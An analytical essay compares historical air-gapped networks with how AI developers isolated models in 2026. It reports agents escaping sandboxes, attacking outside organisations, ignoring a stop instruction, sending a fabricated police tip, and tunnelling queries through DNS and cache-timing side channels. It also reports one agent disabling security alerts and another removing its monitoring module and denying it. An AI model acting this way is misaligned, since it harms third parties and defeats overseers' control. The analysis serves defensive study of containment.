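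Anthropic blamed both the misconfiguration and the models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company called the incidents "a failure of operational security" and named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The models had some excuse, because they had been told that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. But a model that scanned 9,000 addresses for one fictional company had plenty of evidence to the contrary.

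On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Unlike the incidents above, this one involved no failure of isolation, because the researchers had deliberately switched on internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also makes this distinction.

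The misconfigured tests are in one way more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face for whether isolation can last. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws, and better software would have made that harder. In the misconfigured tests the barrier was missing, and nobody checked for months, although a technician could have discovered the open connection in a minute by trying to load a public web page from inside the test.

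### OpenAI's stored copy of the web

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models on research clusters where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and says it then addressed the remaining kinds of work one at a time. By late August it was building its network controls to a new standard, under which an intruder who takes over a single sandbox or supporting service should still be unable to reach the internet. Artifactory would have failed that standard because it was the only barrier between the sandboxes and the internet.

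OpenAI also tightened its rules for staff. When monitoring software reports a severe problem, they now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, whereas in May and July the agents were able to continue for weeks.

OpenAI's larger step was to remove live internet access from all of its frontier (most capable) models during training. Many of these models will later browse websites and use applications for customers, so they need practice. OpenAI saved and indexed a vast number of web pages and gave its agents browsers and other tools that work only with this material. For example, an agent can learn to find a hotel and fill in a booking form without sending the booking to a real hotel.

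OpenAI offers organisations that use ChatGPT a similar choice between live and stored pages. On its help page, OpenAI recommends the stored version for general research but warns that it may fail if the user needs a particular page or its newest version. These drawbacks matter less in training, because a model can learn how to search using last month's pages.

On 20 September a research model got out of this offline environment because of a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates computer names into network addresses. Closed networks generally need some form of DNS too, so their machines can find one another. The model gained limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped its frontier training, announced the pause before the end of the month and resumed on 1 October.

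According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company had already removed live access and built the offline world when the model found a way outside it. Some news reports give the impression that OpenAI moved its training offline because of this incident. The arrangement had therefore already failed once when OpenAI publicly announced offline training on 23 October. To its credit, OpenAI discovered the failure in days, compared with weeks for the attack on Hugging Face and months for Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

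### The connections that remained

After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections a model might use to reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, Business Standard reports. All three are hard to do without. Engineers use metrics to see whether a training run is going well and whether any chips have failed. Logs record what the agents did. Authentication checks whether a person or program requesting access has a right to it. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* says OpenAI currently considers complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

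Some of the remaining links to the outside therefore exist for safety work. A developer that cut every link might also be unable to see what its model was doing, unless it moved the monitoring staff and their software inside the boundary.

Data diodes could in principle carry the metrics and logs, which only have to leave. A model could still send stolen data out over such a link, but it could not browse the web or look up an answer, because nothing would come back. It might also be able to attack the computer that receives the logs, since the Slammer worm infected each victim with a single packet and needed no reply. Diodes are less suited to authentication, which requires a reply. OpenAI could run the whole authentication service inside the boundary, but staff would then have to update its list of users by some other route.

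During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents, running on its most capable hacking models, to look for weaknesses in this setup. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The company says the agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", and that the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers that keep one agent's work apart from another's. They passed messages between isolated machines through side effects in shared hardware, a real example of the covert channels that early writers on boxing worried about.

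The OpenAI statement that ETV Bharat reproduces sounds more reassuring. In it, the company says the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring. Both statements can be true if the agents got partly out but set off an alarm each time, in which case the isolation depends heavily on the alarms. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had tested OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

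The finding about residual connections is probably the most useful evidence from the year's failures, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it. It also fits the poor record of sandboxing products that Babcock and colleagues described in 2017. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor, a widely used sandbox. The developers of Brotli, a common data compression tool, had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing that it was dangerous. They had not released a new version, so even people who kept their software fully up to date would still have had the flaw.

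Few owners of industrial networks have searched their remaining links this hard. OpenAI has set aside computing power to repeat the exercise continuously and says it will consider the results when deciding whether a training run can go ahead. The testing should keep finding flaws as long as the attacking models are at least as capable as the one in training. The difficulty comes when a new model is better at hacking than the models that tested its sandbox, and OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models may find unknown weaknesses.

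### Anthropic's cut-off and the terms for reconnecting

On 9 October Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. Its models had legitimate access to the web in many of these tests, and some of them had misused it. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several cases:

- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in the tool and used it to run commands on the university's server.
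- Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it.
- In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. The system marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it.
- Some models got at data behind paywalls, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on their web tools.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of this happened while Anthropic's staff were using the models for their own work, not in tests. Several of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic informed those agencies and the White House.

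Anthropic said the cases did minimal harm and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier, yet they led to the wider cut-off. The break-ins had a specific, fixable cause, a connection that should not have existed. In October the connections were working as intended and the trouble came from what the models did with them, so the only quick remedy, short of changing the models, was to remove the access.

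Anthropic is also removing or repairing training exercises that reward a model for getting around restrictions, and it has added software that detects and blocks unsafe actions on the web. In a trial, the software blocked all the reported cases. This is weak evidence, because its developers already knew about those cases and the next incident will probably look different.

Both companies present the loss of internet access as temporary. Anthropic will keep its restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI will train offline until its safeguards have improved enough to "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not say what improvements would be enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026),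 a Greek report, adds the requirement that OpenAI be able at all times to prevent a model from gaining unauthorised access to the open internet.

An outsider could not use any of these conditions to judge whether it was time to reconnect. The American military set specific conditions when it relaxed its 2008 ban on USB drives, and a nuclear plant's isolation is part of its licence. An AI developer sets its own condition, decides when it has met it, and bears the cost of every week of delay. Nothing outside the two companies would stop them from reconnecting too early, though they might not do so. OpenAI kept its training paused for 11 days in September despite strong commercial reasons to hurry.

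### Whether some tests should stay online

OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves some tests that need it. The main argument for keeping those tests is that customers will use the finished model on the live web, which a stored copy can't fully reproduce. A stored copy can include a fake form that records whether the model pressed "submit", which would have caught Haiku's mistake. But it can't reproduce the model's exploit of the university's tool, which depended on software running on the university's server. Developers can build replicas of some services, but a replica contains only the faults its builders thought of or happened to copy.

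A model may also behave differently if its surroundings look like an exercise. Anthropic's models attacked real companies in tests whose instructions described a simulation, and one of them stopped after recognising that it had gone outside the exercise. A developer who tests only offline learns how the model acts in something that looks like a test. In the UK institute's experiment, the researchers chose to connect Mythos 5, which gave more direct evidence of what the model would do with a real connection.

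Live tests, however, put outsiders at risk. The university, the police force and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The UK institute found no real-world harm from its own test, but that is little evidence that testing the next model would be safe. These tests also often run with safeguards turned off so that researchers can measure what a model is capable of. A sensible compromise would be to measure dangerous skills offline and reserve the live web for models with their ordinary safeguards on. The developer could begin with websites whose owners have consented and require a person to approve anything the model submits.

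Testing everything offline would not remove the risk either, because the model would then first get access to the live web when customers use it. OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners before everyone else. This limits the number of people exposed, but if the developer has tested only offline, those partners are the first to test the model on the live web.

### What a true air gap would cost

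Offline training still falls short of the official definition of an air gap, because data keeps moving automatically over connections used for logging and other purposes. An OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously wrote in September that almost everything he published drew five to ten comments asking why the company doesn't simply unplug the machines. According to InfoCom, he answered that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train; all of these researchers need access.

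Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that if a company cut its data centres off from the internet, it would in effect have to move its research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

The first half of his argument is probably too strong. SIPRNet, the US military's secret network, reaches distant bases over encrypted lines, so its users don't have to work near the servers. An AI developer could likewise link a few guarded offices to its data centre by a private network, keep that whole network separate from the internet, and give each researcher a second computer for email and the web. This is expensive, and it is easier for the military, whose staff already work on guarded bases. RAND's design for a secure data centre doesn't help here because it is meant for finished models.

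Lost time would probably cost more than the second computers. If 2,000 researchers each lost one hour of an eight-hour day to carrying files across, waiting for approvals and working without online tools, the company would lose the work of 250 full-time researchers. No developer has published a figure, so the actual loss may be higher or lower.

Poor isolation also delays research and harms other organisations. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause alone lasted 11 days, or 3% of a year. If such a pause stopped all research, which it doesn't, the lost time would equal about 15 minutes of each researcher's day over a year. By that crude measure, one pause a year takes less research time than a strict air gap, unless the air gap is very well run. The comparison leaves out the engineers' work on repairs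 and the harm to others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations bear much of the cost of investigating it.

The second half of Adler's argument, about acting alone, is harder to answer. A developer that isolates its research bears the whole burden while its rivals work faster, and part of the benefit goes to companies like Hugging Face that would otherwise be attacked. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but isolation would still slow the researchers' work.

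## What the cases share and how far they carry over to AI

A factory, an enrichment plant and an AI developer isolate their systems for different reasons, so a lesson from one may not apply to the others. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Why it was isolated | What connecting offered | Who added links | What failed | Was isolation restored? | What kept it in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
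| Power companies and factories | By default, with nothing useful to connect to | Live production figures, remote support, central control | Managers, vendors, security staff | In Ukraine, intruders used the staff's own remote access | Seldom; owners added firewalls and buffer zones | Very little |
| Small waterworks | By default | Fewer trips to pumps and tanks | Operators, vendors, contractors | Strangers could reach controllers over the internet | Partly; most exposed controllers stayed online | Only voluntary advice |
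| Natanz | To keep out spies and saboteurs | Unknown | Nobody, as far as outsiders know | Somebody carried malware in | No known link to remove | Probably fear of sabotage |
| US military networks | To protect secrets | Shared intelligence, quick file transfers | Agencies that opened their databases, staff with USB drives | A worm came in on a drive; insiders took documents out | Partly; a ban on USB drives, later with exceptions | Approval for each crossing point, and a second network for unclassified work |
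| Nuclear reactors | Safety | Operating data at headquarters | Plant staff, a consultant | A worm came in over the consultant's line | Yes, by about 2012 | Licences and inspections |
| Language models on classified networks | To protect the users' documents | Newer models, faster corrections | Nobody, as far as outsiders know | No published breach | Not needed | The rules of the classified networks |
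| OpenAI and Anthropic | To keep unfinished models away from outside systems | Software packages, monitoring, realistic tests | Engineers, and a test supplier by mistake | Models reached the internet and attacked other organisations | Partly, in 2026 | The companies' own policies |

Isolation eroded most completely at factories and waterworks, whose owners had never chosen it and faced few rules against connecting their systems once connections became useful. Iran and the American military isolated their networks to keep enemies out, and there is no public evidence that either connected its protected network directly to the internet. The reactors show both patterns. In 2003, federal rules already kept their safety systems separate, but the less strictly regulated networks around those systems had gained connections.

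The premise that usefulness wears down isolation holds well for isolation that came about by default, and less well for isolation that an owner chose and paid for. AI developers chose theirs, which is encouraging. But the owners who kept a chosen isolation for years were governments or companies that needed a government licence, and none of them sold online access to the system it had isolated.

Every owner also left some way in for maintenance. Technicians brought files to Natanz, reactor staff carry in software updates on scanned drives, and OpenAI let its sandboxes fetch software packages. In Ukraine and at the waterworks, Natanz, Davis-Besse and OpenAI, the trouble came through a route that existed for maintenance or remote work. The military's worm arrived by a nearly equivalent route, the drives that people used for everyday transfers. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are the clearest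 exception, because the open connection had no purpose.

Most re-isolation followed an incident that became public, but the speed depended on how many owners had to act. Strategic Command banned USB drives within weeks of the worm's discovery, and OpenAI restricted its research clusters as soon as it learned of the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases the organisation that suffered the failure also controlled the links. Reactor operators took almost ten years to act after Davis-Besse and needed a federal rule, and many waterworks were still exposed in 2026 despite the Unitronics attacks of 2023. An incident seems to prompt far more action from the organisation that suffered it than from other organisations.

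Even then, the owners kept exceptions. About 12% of SIPRNet computers could still write to removable media after the WikiLeaks releases, and OpenAI kept links for metrics, logging and authentication. Isolation lasted best where a link needed approval from someone other than the person who wanted it, such as a licensing agency or a military authority. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly decide for themselves which links to allow, so in that respect they look more like factories than nuclear reactors.

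### How risk grows with the number of links

McGurk's teams found that companies had 11 links to their control networks on average, and 250 at the extreme. To see how much that difference matters, suppose that each link has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder through, a figure invented for illustration. Suppose also that the links are independent, so a breach of one does not change the chance of a breach of another.

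Adding up the chances would give 250% for 250 links, which is impossible. It is easier to start with the chance that every link holds. If *p* is the chance that one link fails, that link holds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent links all hold with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each link has a 1% chance of being breached in a year (*p* = 0.01), the chance of at least one breach that year is about 10.5% with 11 links and about 92% with 250. A company that keeps its 11 links for ten years has about a 67% chance of at least one breach.

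Independence is a fair assumption if the danger comes from many unrelated criminals who each stumble on a different link, but a poor one if a single adversary probes every link. Such an adversary may need only a week to try all 11. If each link has a 1% chance of having a flaw this adversary can use, the chance that at least one does is still 10.5%, but the owner faces all of that risk in the first week. If the adversary finds nothing, the second week adds little risk unless somebody changes the software or the adversary improves, both of which happen often at an AI developer.

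The links may also share a flaw. If all of them run the same program and the only danger is one weakness in it, they either all fail or all hold. The chance of a breach is then 1% whether there are 11 links or 250, and removing links does not help unless all of them are removed.

The 1% itself depends on who is looking. OpenAI's attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that it had kept connected, so for them the figure was probably closer to 90%:

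| Chance that a link fails | 1 link | 3 links | 11 links | 250 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10.5% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 69% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last row is too pessimistic for an ordinary training run. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that the attacking agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and had its code and configuration details, which a model in training might lack. The flaws they found also gave only limited forms of internet access. But the row does show that cutting links is no longer enough at 90%, where going from 11 links to 3 changes almost nothing.

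A second barrier behind the first does more, because the adversary has to get through both. If each has a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together 10% of the time. According to Diario TI, OpenAI responded to its September escape by adding blocks in two independent layers.

### A threat that starts inside

Most air gaps keep attackers out, whereas isolating an AI means keeping it in, so the cases of factories, waterworks and Natanz are only indirect precedents. The military leaks are closer precedents because Manning and Teixeira were already inside the boundary, as an AI agent in a sandbox is. The controls for insiders also carry over to AI.

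An AI ought to be easier to supervise than an employee, since its developer can record every command and read its working notes. The model that escaped from OpenAI's offline environment on 20 September is a useful test of that. Diario TI says the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and it tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then discovered that the environment's DNS service was forwarding requests outside.

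Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes how the model then hid its questions inside domain names, sent them out as address lookups and got answers back from a public chatbot. OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the first answer, and a reviewer took it up three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and the model continued for almost two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Teixeira's supervisors also noticed what he was doing and failed to stop him, though in his case it went on for months.

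Reading the notes may also become less useful. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI thinks its ability to monitor its models' chain of thought is already getting worse.

None of the older cases closely parallels what happened at OpenAI in early October, when two AI agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary programming work. Clubic reports that one, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off alerts to the security team. The other, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had taken routine programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

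In a factory, the engineer who leaves a firewall rule open and the intruder who uses it are different people. When AI agents maintain the systems that confine them, the same program can do both. It could remove a safeguard by mistake, as a busy technician might, and later benefit from its absence without having planned an escape. A developer could avoid this by keeping agents away from the code that monitors them, but would then need people to maintain that code.

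Outside attackers also remain a problem. TecnoAndroid reports that in September researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach internal code repositories. An AI developer's barrier has to keep intruders out as well as keep the model in, and an intruder who gets through could open a way out for the model.

### A program more skilled than its keepers

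A confined AI may come to understand computers better than the people who confine it. The owners of older systems have also faced opponents more skilled than they were. A waterworks with one IT employee has little chance against a government's hackers, and the makers of Stuxnet outclassed the staff at Natanz.

The air gap at Natanz made the attackers' skill harder to use, because they could not count on steering their program once it was inside. But an AI inside the barrier can try something, see the result and try again, as the intruders in Ukraine could.

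In September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, disputed the usual view that even a brilliant program has no route out of a machine with no connections. In remarks that circulated widely, he said academic studies had shown two isolated computers, placed side by side, communicating through their temperature sensors. According to TecnoAndroid, one computer heats up by working its processor hard, and the other reads the temperature changes as a code, using sensors that normally control its fans. A later TecnoAndroid article includes Brown's condition that the model must be capable and determined enough.

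Brown is right that such a channel can exist, since researchers demonstrated one in 2015. But two isolated machines that signal to each other are still isolated from everything else. Information gets out only if the signal reaches a connected machine or a person, and something at that end is listening for it. That requirement probably helps explain why ESET found no confirmed use of such methods in a real attack.

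A heat channel is also slow. At one bit per second, a high estimate for heat passing between two computers, a 20-character password would take less than three minutes to send, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years. The developer can block this channel by keeping isolated and connected machines in different rooms.

This answer is somewhat weaker for AI than for ordinary malware. An outside attacker has to plant the receiver, whereas an AI developer might already run a copy of the same model on a connected machine in the next rack. That copy could act as the receiver if the two had a way to establish a shared code.

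OpenAI researchers have tested a related channel, according to TecnoAndroid. They placed agents in separate virtual machines, with no network connection or shared writable files, and asked them to exchange made-up secrets. The agents used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One agent pushed selected data out of the cache, and the other timed how long the data took to load again. It reconstructed the message from the pattern of fast and slow load times.

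These agents shared a processor, so they were far less separate than Brown's two computers, and the secret passed only from one confined agent to another. Signals between confined agents still matter because agents can use them to work together, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service before attacking Hugging Face.

The July attack is evidence about badly isolated networks, which is a separate matter from Brown's point. TecnoAndroid notes that critics objected that the package service had left the agents' isolation incomplete and that the agents had instructions not to give up. There is no comparable evidence yet of a model escaping from a machine that really had no connections.

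### Connections that the business needs

A power company can sell electricity without connecting its control systems to the internet, but AI developers sell agents that browse the web. OpenAI's Dots, for example, visit websites and use applications for their owners, according to Engadget.

By training on stored pages, OpenAI can keep a model offline until it is finished and still sell one that browses the web. The isolation then has to last only from the start of training until release, a period of months. An air gap has less time to erode in those months than in the decades a reactor stays in service.

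Isolating each model only briefly offers less protection than it seems to, because the training environment outlasts the model. From one model to the next, researchers change the tools, add data sets and ask for exceptions. The environment has as much time to gain outside links as a factory does, and each new model may be better at finding those links.

Training also needs constant traffic, which people who work on securing it regard as a serious obstacle to an air gap. Edher (2026), who works on infrastructure and security at Anthropic, gave a talk at a security conference in San Francisco, *So you think you can airgap?*, that treated a true air gap as impractical for remote research. OpenAI has a similar difficulty because, according to Clubic, its researchers still direct their experiments remotely. People who secure training have a reason to emphasise the difficulty, since their employers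 would bear the cost of an air gap, but they also know the work better than their critics do.

However, much of the traffic during AI training passes between chips in the same data centre, and an air gap around the building would not affect it. Researchers do have to exchange code, instructions and measurements with the chips from outside the building, but a separate network like SIPRNet could carry these. Military programmers already write software on air-gapped networks, though they find it annoying and it makes working from home difficult.

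Constant traffic therefore rules out unplugging the machines, but they could still run on a separate network that includes the researchers. Whether a company would accept such a network depends on how much speed and convenience it is willing to give up. The military has shown only that a government will pay for one.

### Few developers, like few reactor operators

Nuclear reactors are the best civilian precedent for lasting isolation, partly because there are so few of them. Few companies train the most capable AI models, so a few dozen inspectors could also visit all of them, as NRC inspectors visit nuclear power plants.

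The objection is that AI doesn't stay with the companies that first develop it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the risks of AI with those of nuclear technology but finds a key difference, which is that AI spreads faster. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model spreads easily once somebody releases its weights or the know-how reaches open communities.

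Copying a model is easy, but training a new one at the frontier takes very many chips. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, and several propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so regulators can count them. Baker argues in one of these works that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. In another, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

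The small number of developers makes it easier to inspect how they isolate models in training, but does little to contain a model whose weights are already public. In October, TecnoAndroid reported a series of high-profile cyber attacks around the world, attributed largely to versions of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with its safeguards removed. An air gap at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented those attacks.

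The comparison with reactors is weaker on incentives. A reactor operator gains little from an inbound link and can lose its licence, whereas an AI developer gains a good deal from connecting and holds no similar licence. Outside evaluators would also have less authority than reactor inspectors. Anthropic promised in September to admit some, probably from the nonprofit METR. They may do excellent work, but they would be there at the company's invitation and couldn't shut anything down. TecnoAndroid also points out that METR has close ties to Anthropic and that researchers keep moving between the two.

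Some researchers want to apply the engineering of nuclear reactors to AI, as well as their regulation. A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes Guillotine, a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) that James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali propose for confining powerful models that might act against their owners. It would be air-gapped, enforced by hardware and equipped with fail-safes, much like the containment structures at nuclear plants.

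A containment structure is in one way a better model for boxing an AI than the data diodes at the same plant, because it keeps something dangerous in. But engineers can calculate how much pressure an accident would produce and build the walls to withstand it. Guillotine's designers can make their barrier stronger, but they can't know how strong it needs to be, because nobody can calculate the most ingenious thing a future model might try.

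### Failures that reach the record

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Pumping stations that never had a modem and classified laboratories that never lost a disc don't make the news. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 isolated networks and intruders breach 50 of them in ten years. Journalists write one story each on 40 of the breached networks and 10 of the 950 that held. Someone who read all 50 stories would conclude that isolation fails 80% of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

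This bias matters for the claim that isolation usually erodes. That claim is about rates, so it needs evidence collected whether or not a system had failed. The bias does not affect the claim that intruders can breach an isolated system, which needs only one good case.

Some evidence of that kind exists, including the NRC's inspections of every American reactor site and Forescout's count, which put fully isolated network segments at 13%. This evidence supports the claim that isolation has become uncommon in ordinary industry. No comparable survey measures how often intruders breach the systems that stay isolated, so we can't estimate a breach rate from the famous cases.

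The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because malware on isolated machines can go unnoticed. If intruders in the invented example had breached another 100 networks without being detected, the true rate would be 15%. Erosion is even harder to see, because companies don't announce that they have installed a modem. The record therefore overrepresents dramatic failures and misses both the air gaps that held and the failures that were never noticed or reported. Nobody knows which of these missing groups is larger.

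The record for AI is shorter and depends more on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic look bad partly because they searched their records and published what they found. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of tests, so a developer that never looked could honestly report no incidents. A list of disclosed escapes is therefore a poor guide to which developer isolates its models best.

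Companies may also have their own reasons for stressing danger. TecnoAndroid cites a survey of 50 large corporate buyers in which 70% thought AI developers should slow down, but only 20% saw the developers' own proposed slowdowns as genuine safety measures. The sceptics suspect, among other things, that the developers want to shape regulation in their favour or keep selling their current models for longer. But the disclosures of 2026 involved real victims, some of whom could contradict a false account, so self-interest is more likely to have affected how the companies explained the incidents than to have led them to invent any.

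### What historical comparisons can support

Researchers have considered the limits of such comparisons mostly for nuclear weapons. Hatz collects several warnings from the works in the review. Ord points out that nobody can observe how history would have gone if one decision had been different, and that complex processes rarely unfold the same way twice. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear technology is a single case and that the historical record may be biased.

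Seven cases are only a little better evidence than one, because several of them share causes. Factories and waterworks, for example, bought similar controllers and took similar advice. Comparing the seven also can't show which of the reactors' advantages was essential. A forecaster who turned a count of the table's rows into a probability would be claiming far more precision than the cases allow.

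Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, show which approaches failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A difference can itself be the lesson, as when a policy that worked for uranium does not work for software. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the selection probably favours authors who found the comparison productive. This exclusion also means that the review covers policy advice more than forecasting.

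Soviet spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos, the guarded site where the United States designed the atomic bomb. Ord concludes that even with security that tight, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He therefore warns against postponing safety work until shortly before powerful AI arrives, because the leading developer would have little time to do it. Yampolskiy and others value confinement mainly for the time it provides. If Ord is right, competitors may limit that time more than the strength of the confinement does, because a developer can't take its time studying a confined model when a rival is about to release a similar one.

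Hatz also observes that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. This has already happened with isolation. In 2024 OpenAI worried mainly about theft of model weights, and the closest precedent was a classified network with foreign spies outside. Two years later its models were breaking out of their sandboxes, so the closest precedent became an insider. By October 2026 some agents were also altering the software that monitored them, and no case in the table closely matches that.

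Resemblances are also easy to find after the fact. OpenAI's package service looks like a factory's update server to anyone who already knows the service failed. The comparison would deserve more trust if it predicted something nobody knows yet. The industrial cases suggest, for instance, that if a year passes without a public escape, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have more connections into their training environments than in October 2026, and that most of the new ones will be for maintenance or convenience. The companies could check this by keeping a dated list of these connections.
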